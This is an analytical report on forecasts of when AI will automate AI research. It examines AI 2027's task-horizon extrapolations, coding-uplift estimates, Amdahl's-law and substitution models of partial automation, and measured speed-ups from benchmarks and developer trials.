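*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast behind its early milestones, and one of their two methods extends METR's trend. Lifland gave a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40% to horizons growing faster than exponentially, even before AI speeds up research. Both gave most of the remaining probability to plain exponential growth.

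Their main argument is that each further doubling may need fewer new skills. For a person, moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks seems a bigger step than moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks, since someone who can plan and run a one-month project has most of the skills needed for a two-month one. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that this applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. If an AI has to train on many tasks of each new length, the later doublings could be as hard as the early ones.

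Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that an agent can keep going indefinitely if it keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes. In Ord's model, where an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake, an agent that catches 90% of those mistakes has a horizon ten times as long as one that catches none. Catching 99% makes it a hundred times as long, and catching all of them removes the limit. The horizon can therefore grow without bound even though the share of mistakes caught cannot exceed 100%. Redwood Research thinks that software tasks with easy checks have already entered this regime.

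The second argument is that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, and an exponential never does. The AI Futures Project relies on this argument in its 2025 model. It holds only under the comparative reading of "horizon", and Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted in a footnote that METR's definition might never produce an infinite value. It is also weak evidence about the next few years because, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, the horizon could jump at the end instead of curving upwards smoothly.

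### A schedule that reaches infinity

To put faster growth into numbers, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Their starting point was an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + 3.28 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

As with the Solomonoff series, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here ten times the first period, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

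The table shows this schedule beside a plain exponential and one with a 5% reduction. All horizons are in working hours.

| Months after March 2025 | No reduction | 5% reduction | 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 10 | 17 | 38 |
| 36 | 64 | 250 | 9,900 |
| 48 | 410 | 7,400 | infinite since month 45 |

After a year, the three curves are too close for METR's measurements to separate. After three years, the horizon is a week and a half of work on one curve and five years on another. By the time the gap is wide enough to measure, two of the three horizons have passed 16 hours, the point at which METR's tasks stop being reliable. Past data can't show which curve is right either, because a handful of noisy points will fit many curves that later diverge.

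The date when the horizon becomes infinite also doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a ten-year horizon, which the 10% schedule reaches after 37 months. If AI's horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, or 60 billion times shorter, the schedule would still reach a ten-year horizon after 45 months, only eight months later. On a plain exponential, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years. The forecast therefore comes mainly from the shape of the curve.

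Lifland replies that the shape and the starting point aren't independent. Anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also assign a lower probability to faster-than-exponential growth, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but the original forecast didn't link the two. When it used the faster curve, the reduction began immediately and was always exactly 10%.

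In May 2025 Lifland revised the forecast so that the chance of shrinking doubling times rises with the horizon, and the size of the reduction is uncertain. He and his colleagues later withdrew one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times, that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. If older models waited longer for release, they were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, so the improvement since then took longer than it seems. That counts against acceleration.

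Forecasts still depend heavily on the choice of curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating curve with an exponential delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, gave 2030. He was inclined not to treat that recent speed-up as a sign that horizons were heading to infinity. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones with no reason to go infinite, and a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could explain all of it.

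### From a horizon to an automated coder

To get from horizons to a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon is long enough. In *AI 2027* the target was a "superhuman coder". With 5% of a company's computing power, this AI could run 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. Lifland thought this would require a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a six-week horizon would be enough.

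Lifland first judged that a six-month horizon on real work would be sufficient. He then raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people it timed were neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code. The two requirements are more than six doublings apart, which is over two years at 4.5 months per doubling.

The AI Futures Project's later model has a weaker target, the "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he had also just adopted. Together with new data, these changes moved his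 median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a co-author relays Kokotajlo's explanation of why a finite horizon should be enough. Kokotajlo argues that the AI only has to reach a kind of escape velocity, where its horizon grows fast enough that every task it needs to do is shorter than its horizon by the time it has to do it. The co-author admits to not fully understanding this argument, and attributes the main difference between their forecasts to "vibes".

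### From an automated coder to a speed-up

*AI 2027* converted milestones into research speeds using a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. For the superhuman coder milestone, Jurkovic estimated a multiplier of 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20, and Lifland estimated 8.5, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. These estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed a superhuman coder, and the wide intervals reflect that uncertainty.

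The multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from more computing power, which the coder doesn't speed up. Multipliers of 5.5 and 8.5 therefore make overall progress about 3.3 and 4.8 times as fast. Research output also rises less than the productivity of individual researchers. For example, they suggested that an AI that had mastered METR's eight-hour research problems might make many researchers 50% more productive but speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 15%, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

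The forecast then had to fill in the years between 2025 and the superhuman coder, and here two errors crept in. One was a programming mistake. The authors meant the extra speed, the multiplier minus one, to grow exponentially along the way. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should be

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

Their code left out the subtraction and computed 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1), which is 3.06. This error made progress in the middle years too fast and moved the median date by about nine months.

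The original forecast also confused research effort with the rate of progress. It assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research and kept it there, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. That holds only if ideas never get harder to find. If λ and β both equal one in the research equation, doubling effort once doubles the rate of progress at first, but the gain has vanished by the time technology has doubled once. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters hadn't realized they were making this assumption. When Lifland corrected it in May 2025, the median date in the horizon-based forecast became 13 months later, a far larger shift than any of his other changes caused.

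The AI Futures Model rebuilt the whole calculation in December 2025. With Lifland's parameters, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the original forecast. Two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input added one year, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another. The fifth year came mainly from new estimates of how horizons grow.

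In the new model, after AI automates coding, it still has to automate "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. If only taste improves, with no more computing power or coding, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 1.2 times as long as the one before in the model's median case, so progress slows down. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The uncertainty is large, and in 38% of the new model's simulations each doubling still takes less time than the last.

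### Measuring the speed-up directly

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had lost confidence in horizons as the main input, because it was no longer sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder and it knew that people disagreed strongly about the curve. It kept the horizon method and added one based on AI companies' revenue, but gave the most weight to a third, "coding uplift". Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

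An uplift of 1 means AI is no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table varies one estimate at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift needed | Months to an automated coder |
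|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The uplift needed now matters little, since using the full model's figure of 32 adds only four months. In the older method, it corresponds to the required horizon, for which Lifland's range runs from one month to 1,200 years. That range covers almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. Present uplift matters much more than the uplift needed, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for present uplift.

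The five-month doubling time is partly a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about three and a half months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model, and then to five out of respect for colleagues who felt growth was slower. The surveys are also hard to compare, because the first gave a median for 30 heavy users and the second a geometric mean.

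His estimates also imply an answer to this report's central question, at least for coding. If the horizon doubles every four months and uplift minus one (the extra speed from AI) doubles every five, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the extra speed by 1.74. At an uplift of 2, coding then goes from 2 to 2.74 times its unaided speed, a rise of 37%. The same doubling would have added 7% when uplift was 1.1, and it would add 67% at an uplift of 10. On these figures, doubling the horizon never doubles coding speed, though it comes closer as unaided work becomes a smaller share of the total. In the full model, uplift minus one grows faster as full automation approaches, so doubling the horizon could then more than double coding speed.

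One reader of the AI Futures Project's update doubted that an uplift of any size shows that a company could fire its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the rest, uplift would be 20, which is Kokotajlo's threshold, but the work would still stop without the people. The full model handles this by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, which is plausible but is the point in dispute.

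All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. In the comments on a forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together as the evidence came in. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

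### How the predictions have fared

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August its estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

This is a good result for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, even considering that the forecasters graded it themselves. They say their biggest error was in predicting the public's awareness of AI. Research uplift, which matters more here, has also progressed much more slowly relative to the scenario than most other measures, partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Some political predictions also failed, including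 one that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

The grades don't yet cover the explosive part of the scenario, which hasn't had time to happen or fail. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation or a voluntary pause would not count against them.

### A year-long horizon without automated research

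Many researchers expect that an AI with a horizon of a month or a year on METR's tidy tasks would still be far from able to do research by itself.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, which they didn't base on horizons alone, shows how wide the gap might be. It starts from the date when the forecasters expected AI to master METR's eight-hour research problems. Lifland's median estimate was that AI would then take 18 months to reach 80% reliability on month-long software projects with clear instructions and tests. Jurkovic's was 16 months. The method then adds time for the remaining gaps: large codebases, vague goals without tests, several projects at once, specialized skills, lower cost and higher speed, and anything the forecasters had overlooked. Their median estimates for these gaps add up to about another 25 months for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic, all at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters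 from FutureSearch, an outside company, estimated about 62 months. The AI would then be a superhuman coder, which by definition need not be able to choose research projects.

The forecasters differ most on how long AI will take to close the gap in handling vague goals without tests. Lifland allowed six months, Jurkovic three and FutureSearch eighteen. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that an AI able to finish very long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, which would close at least half the gap. FutureSearch was less sure that AI would learn so soon to plan without readily available feedback.

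The error-recovery argument for infinite horizons somewhat supports FutureSearch's caution. Redwood Research observes that agents do well on easily checked software because they can keep iterating, but that on many other tasks they have poor judgement and trouble recognizing their own mistakes. Since an agent can't fix mistakes it doesn't notice, its horizon could become enormous on checkable tasks and stay short on the rest of research.

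Some early evidence points the other way. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. The group had not published the evaluation by August, and its tasks, like METR's, had verifiable answers.

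## How a longer horizon changes the share of research AI can do

An AI that can do only part of research speeds up the whole by less than it speeds up that part. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and an AI does half of the work three times as fast. That half then takes about 17 hours instead of 50, while the other half still takes 50. The whole project takes about 67 hours, so it goes 1.5 times as fast.

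Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer little if part of every program has to run on just one of them. If AI does a share α of the work and does it s times as fast as people, then

total speed = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/s)

Total speed can't exceed 1/(1 − α), however large s becomes. That limit is 2 if AI does half the work and 10 if it does 90%. Once s is large, further gains therefore depend mainly on how quickly the human-only share, 1 − α, shrinks as horizons grow.

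METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this limit, assuming that AI is so fast at the tasks it can do that people never wait for it. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, put the automated share of AI research at 25 to 50% in January 2026, which would make research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. He describes his inputs as educated guesses.

### Ranking research by task length

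Tadepalli instead works out the share from the task horizon. He ranks all the tasks in AI research by how long a human expert needs for each, and weights them by hours, so that one 40-hour task counts as much as forty one-hour tasks. In his model, an AI can do exactly the tasks shorter than its horizon. The human-only share is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon.

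How fast this fraction falls depends on how much of the work lies in very long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that above some length h₀ it follows a Pareto distribution, the curve that economists often use for large fortunes:

human-only share at horizon h = (human-only share at h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−k)

The tail index k is higher when long tasks make up less of the work. (This k is unrelated to the steepness of METR's success curve, which was also called k.) Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the share of work that only humans can do by 2^(−k), so each doubling automates the same fraction of the remaining work. That fraction is about 60% with k = 1.31, Tadepalli's main estimate, and about 30% with k = 0.52, the bottom of his range.

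Both values come from the 96 tasks in METR's suite whose lengths are based on timed human attempts. They differ because they assume different starting points for the tail. Tadepalli gets 1.31 from the 15 tasks longer than four hours and 0.52 from the 27 tasks longer than one hour.

### From one hour to four

Suppose half of all research hours go to tasks longer than one hour, and AI works three times as fast as people on the tasks it can do. Now suppose AI's horizon doubles twice, from one hour to four.

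| | One-hour horizon | Four hours, k = 0.52 | Four hours, k = 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only share | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| Total speed, AI three times as fast | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Total speed, AI infinitely fast | 2 | 4.1 | 12 |

A longer horizon speeds up research much more when the AI is also fast. If the AI is three times as fast, two doublings of the horizon give less than one doubling of research speed for either value of k, and even automating everything would only raise the speed to 3. If the AI is infinitely fast, the same two doublings make research about twice as fast with k = 0.52 and six times as fast with k = 1.31.

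A task may not yield the full threefold gain as soon as AI can do it. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that when automation proceeds gradually, firms switch a task to machines at the point where machines and people cost the same. The switch itself doesn't raise productivity, but productivity rises afterward because machines improve faster than people do. AI agents already work faster than people on most tasks they complete, but they fail half the time on tasks right at the horizon, and someone has to check which attempts succeeded.

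The lower value of k, 0.52, suits this example better because Tadepalli fitted it to tasks longer than one hour, but even that looks too high for this step. In the sample of 96 tasks, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of all the hours. Moving the horizon from one hour to four would therefore automate at most 26% of the remaining hours, compared with 51% on the k = 0.52 curve and 84% on the k = 1.31 curve. If real research had the same pattern, the human-only share in the example would fall from 50% to 37% at best, and total speed would rise from 1.5 to 1.7.

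The next doubling, from four hours to eight, would have a much larger effect. It would halve the remaining work, leaving only tasks longer than eight hours, which account for 37% of the sample's hours. A single k can't describe both steps, so a forecast that uses one will be wrong for at least one of them.

### When one task can stand in for another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but laboratories can change the mix somewhat. For example, if AI lets researchers write and run small experiments with almost no effort or expense, they can run a hundred instead of thinking hard about which five to run.

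Economists measure this freedom with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as with car bodies and wheels, where extra wheels are useless without more bodies. As σ rises towards one, extra work of one kind makes up better for a shortage of another. For any σ below one, the tasks are still "complements", meaning that unlimited output on some can't make up for a complete lack of the others.

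In Tadepalli's model, research effort R depends on the labour r that goes into each task, averaged over all tasks in a particular way:

R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

To find the most that L researchers could achieve with unlimited AI labour, write u for the human-only share. On the automated tasks r is infinite. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so these tasks add nothing to the average. The L researchers spread themselves over the remaining share u, which gives each of those tasks L/u. The average is then u × (L/u)^((σ−1)/σ), and putting it into the formula gives

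highest possible R = L × u^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this is L/u, the same as Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast AI. Since u is proportional to h^(−k), the ceiling on research effort is proportional to

h^(k/(1−σ))

The ceiling doubles with each doubling of the horizon only if k equals 1 − σ, and there is no reason to expect that it does. The next table shows the factor by which the ceiling rises when the horizon doubles. It includes k = 0.22, which matches the 26% that METR's tasks allow for the step from one hour to four.

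| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.22 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| k = 1.31 | 2.5 | 10 | 210 |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI labour and human labour in AI research. Tadepalli's main value, 0.61, comes from GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI, and his range runs from 0 to 0.83. With k = 1.31, a doubling of the horizon multiplies the ceiling by about two and a half if σ is 0 and by about two hundred if σ is 0.83. The second figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast, but it shows how quickly the result grows as tasks become easier to substitute for each other.

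The ceiling also assumes unlimited AI labour, which no laboratory has. In the model, effort cannot exceed the human staff plus the AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. The following table shows research effort for the earlier step from one hour to four, with σ = 0.61, as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour per human researcher | 50% human-only | 24% human-only | 8% human-only |
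|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 24 | 77 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | 38 | 620 |

A much longer horizon hardly helps in the top row, because two AI workers per human are soon spread thinly over many more tasks. In the first column, half of the work still needs people, so going from ten AI workers per human to a hundred raises effort by only about a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same bottleneck: if AI can help with only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks taste, each addition of computing power to run more AI becomes less valuable when that computing power grows faster than the human staff.

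The extra research a company gets from doubling the horizon depends on how many AI workers it can afford to run. The gain is close to zero with two AI workers per human but can be large with a hundred.

### A share that never reaches 100%

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, but that doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Amdahl's law limits total speed for any given share of the work that only people can do, and the limit rises as that share shrinks.

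Suppose each improvement in AI halves the share of research that only people can do, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. If AI does its share almost instantly, research goes from 2 to 4 to 8 times its original speed and keeps doubling, although the automated share never reaches 100%. Going from 98% to 99% automation doubles the speed, just as going from zero to 50% does. But if people always have to do some fixed share of the research, that share caps the total speed.

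The gains compound only if the human-only share shrinks fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and AI labour also grows fast enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models the wider economy and finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, they call the opposing force "endogenous dampening". As more AI workers do the same tasks, each additional worker adds less, and growth gradually slows unless they can take on new tasks.

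Kwa's model for METR ties the automated share of research to "effective compute", the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. It leaves out the task horizon, which he considers too poorly defined. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, the share rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. At those four shares, automation makes research labour 2, 3.7, 8.4 and 21 times as productive.

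Kwa's range for that factor runs from about 4.5 to 67. At the growth rates he assumes for early 2026 (fivefold a year in algorithms and 2.6-fold in computing power), one step would take seven to 20 months. In most of his simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, partly because staff and computing power also grow. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. He deliberately made the model conservative, and in its sample runs algorithmic efficiency grows extremely fast but without a self-sustaining acceleration. Research output can therefore increase enormously without such an acceleration when AI can do only part of the work.

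### Length and difficulty

Tadepalli's mapping treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for an AI, but other features of the task matter too. In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that horizons were around 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only a half to a third as long as METR's on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. By his estimates, horizons on the two kinds of work differ by a factor of 40 to 60.

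He saw the gap in his own trials, where he used the same set-up of cooperating agents on two large software projects and one AI research problem. On the software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On the research problem, which was to improve something people had already optimized well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time there on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or deciding which ones to pursue.

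If AI's horizons on real research were shorter than on METR's tasks by a constant factor, the horizon doubling time and the rate at which the human-only share shrinks would not change. The human-only share itself would be larger. With horizons 2.5 times shorter, it would be 1.6 times as large for k = 0.52 and 3.3 times as large for k = 1.31.

A growing gap would be worse, because the work AI improves at more slowly would come to make up most of the work left to automate. Greenblatt believes that taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to do tasks. If the horizon on judgement-heavy work doubles only once for every two doublings of METR's horizon, then with k = 1.31, each doubling of METR's horizon would automate 36% of the remaining judgement-heavy work, rather than the 60% given by Tadepalli's formula.

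Only a modest part of AI research is currently easy to check. Greenblatt's examples are writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most machine-learning research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try. But as he understands it, much of today's progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a lot.

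### METR's tasks and real research

METR did not choose its tasks to represent how AI researchers spend their time. Tadepalli uses them because nobody has published a better list. Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 categories but released only totals. Three quarters of Tadepalli's 96 tasks take less than 1.3 hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while some real research problems take months.

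The lack of longer tasks in the sample probably makes his estimates of k too high. A Pareto tail has no maximum task length, so a sample that stops at 18.5 hours makes very long tasks seem rarer than they are. If k is lower, more of the work is in long tasks, and each doubling of the horizon would automate less of it.

The two other sources he consulted also have problems. One is a METR study in which experienced open-source developers recorded their time on 246 real problems in their own software. It gives k = 1.87 for tasks above four hours, which would mean that each doubling automates 73% of what is left. But METR had asked the developers to provide problems that would take at most two hours and to split up longer ones. The other source is GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest of which takes 605 hours. It gives k = 1.34, close to Tadepalli's main value,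 but he could only count the tasks, not weight them by hours. Few of the occupations have much to do with AI research.

### The edge of the horizon

The mapping also ignores the fact that AI success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping all at once at the horizon. People therefore have to redo some short tasks that an AI has failed.

If k is low, this makes little difference to how fast the human-only share shrinks, because most of the remaining work is in long tasks anyway. If k is high, failures on short tasks become the larger problem. On METR's success curve, with the 50% horizon five times as long as the 80% horizon, each doubling of the horizon cuts the chance of failing a task much shorter than the horizon by about 45%, and the hours people spend on failed short tasks fall by the same proportion. With k = 1.31, the work in long tasks shrinks faster, by 60%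 per doubling, so after enough doublings nearly all the work left for people is failed short tasks. The human-only share then falls by about 45% per doubling, however rare long tasks are, and better reliability on short tasks would reduce it more than a longer horizon would.

### Cutting long projects into short tasks

The length of a task depends partly on how people divide the work, as the developers who split up their problems for METR show. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that many AI researchers' tasks amount to work that takes a person a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. A half-day horizon already covers those tasks. He adds that AI agents now manage other agents, each handling part of a larger job.

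If a three-month project is a string of four-hour tasks, AI with a four-hour horizon can automate most of it, and the mapping understates how useful AI is. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, notice when a result changes the plan, and fit everything together at the end, and that work may not split into short tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar issue, that more research labour helps only as far as people or AI systems can divide a problem, work on the parts at the same time, and recombine the results.

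Large software projects are easy to split into smaller tasks because tests show which part is broken, so agents can fix their bad decisions as they go. A research programme has no equivalent test to show early on that the whole direction is wrong.

### Judgement as the last human task

Deciding what to work on is the part of research most likely to stay with people for good, if any part does. Clark is confident that AI can automate much or perhaps all of AI engineering, but unsure whether it can automate research itself. He thinks that ideas as radical as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare, and that the field mostly advances by scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. He quotes Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

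If "1% inspiration" literally meant 1% of working hours, and AI did all the perspiration instantly while people kept the inspiration, Amdahl's law would limit research to 100 times its current speed. That is still a very large speed-up, so someone can consistently believe both that AI will never have original ideas and that it will transform AI research, although the feedback loop would stop accelerating at some point.

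In Tadepalli's model, a task counts as automated once AI can do it. If AI later becomes better than the best humans at choosing research directions, that counts only as higher efficiency on one task. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which other forecasters consider important.

### Apples within reach

In all of these models an automated task stays automated. Once AI can do it, every later project benefits. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from a different picture, in which the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. AI agents pick quickly but can only reach up to a certain height, and nobody can pick the same apple twice. Their equation, with m for the share of apples within the agents' reach, is

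apples left = m × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − m) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can reach. Spending more on agents doesn't change the second term.

Suppose an agent can reach half the apples on a tree, and a person picks half of the remaining apples each week. One long agent run leaves half the apples on the tree, the same as a week of human work. A second run picks nothing, while a second week of human work would leave a quarter. The agent has a horizon of one week on a tree that no agent has touched and a horizon of zero after that, so two runs are worth only one week of a person's time.

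Suppose a new model has a horizon of two weeks and can therefore reach three quarters of the apples. It picks the ones its predecessor couldn't reach, worth one more week of human work, and then gets stuck too. People continue at the same proportional rate as before. Under these assumptions, doubling the horizon from one week to two moves progress forward by a week, once, and leaves the speed unchanged.

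The jumps can still add up to faster progress if better AI models keep coming. If the horizon doubles every four months, the next jumps are worth two, four, eight and sixteen weeks of one person's work. One person does about sixteen weeks of work in four months, so by the last of these jumps progress is twice as fast as that person could manage alone. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smooth, partly for this reason and partly because companies release AI models often, human discoveries open up new low apples, and AI also speeds up the people, which the theoretical model leaves out.

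They cite a fair amount of evidence that agents run into such limits. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all 20, but they were things like adjusted constants. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR's more restricted speedrun test is based, people have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human invention, an optimization method called Muon, saved 21%. Two of the contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%.

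These comparisons are not entirely fair to the AI systems, which joined when the contest was already well advanced. The evidence also stops in early 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Cunningham and Shetty say in one place that agents at the time could complete tasks that take a professional about a week, and in another that they could complete tasks that take about a month.

AI agents can find improvements that lengthen the horizon of the next generation, which can then find improvements that were previously out of reach. This process sustains itself if each doubling of the horizon yields enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. If there are too few, the process stalls until people bridge the gap, even if many more improvements exist at longer horizons.

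Real AI research contains both kinds of work. Every project needs new experiment code, so automating that coding gives a lasting gain, as in Tadepalli's model. But a training recipe has a limited number of inefficiencies to remove. If a company measures its research speed-up in the weeks after it gets a new model, the measurement will include both effects, and some of the speed-up will fade once the easy improvements are gone.

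## Speed-ups measured so far

Measured speed-ups from AI range from slightly below 1x to more than 50x, mostly because people choose to measure different things. The largest figures are for single tasks with a clear score, and the smallest are for software developers in controlled trials and for the progress of whole laboratories.

### Single tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an exercise that the company gives to every Claude model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours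 to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The size of the improvement also depends on how it is counted. Going from 3 to 52 is a 17-fold improvement, but because successive improvements to code multiply together, it is at least as natural to count doublings of speed, which rose from 1.6 to 5.7. The human researcher manages two doublings in four to eight hours. At that pace, a person would reach a 52-fold speed-up in 11 to 23 hours, or longer if the later doublings are harder to find, as they usually are. Mythos Preview is far better than a person at this exercise, but the 52-fold speed-up doesn't measure how many researchers it replaces.

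Anthropic also describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, which makes the speed-up roughly tenfold.

Anthropic picked that example, though, and models do badly on other debugging problems. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues find that in the published tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people get 8 to 40 hours, but rarely pass the complex debugging problems.

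Failures reduce the average speed-up a lot. Suppose a person spends one hour supervising an AI on a task that would take ten hours by hand. If the AI succeeds, the work goes ten times as fast. If it fails half the time and the person then has to do the task alone, the task takes six hours on average, and the speed-up falls to about 1.7 times.

### Developers

A randomized trial avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one that METR ran in early 2025, the source of Tadepalli's 246 coding problems. Sixteen developers worked on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each problem whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had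 saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. It still matters that they misjudged their own speed-up, because much of the later evidence relies on people's estimates of theirs.

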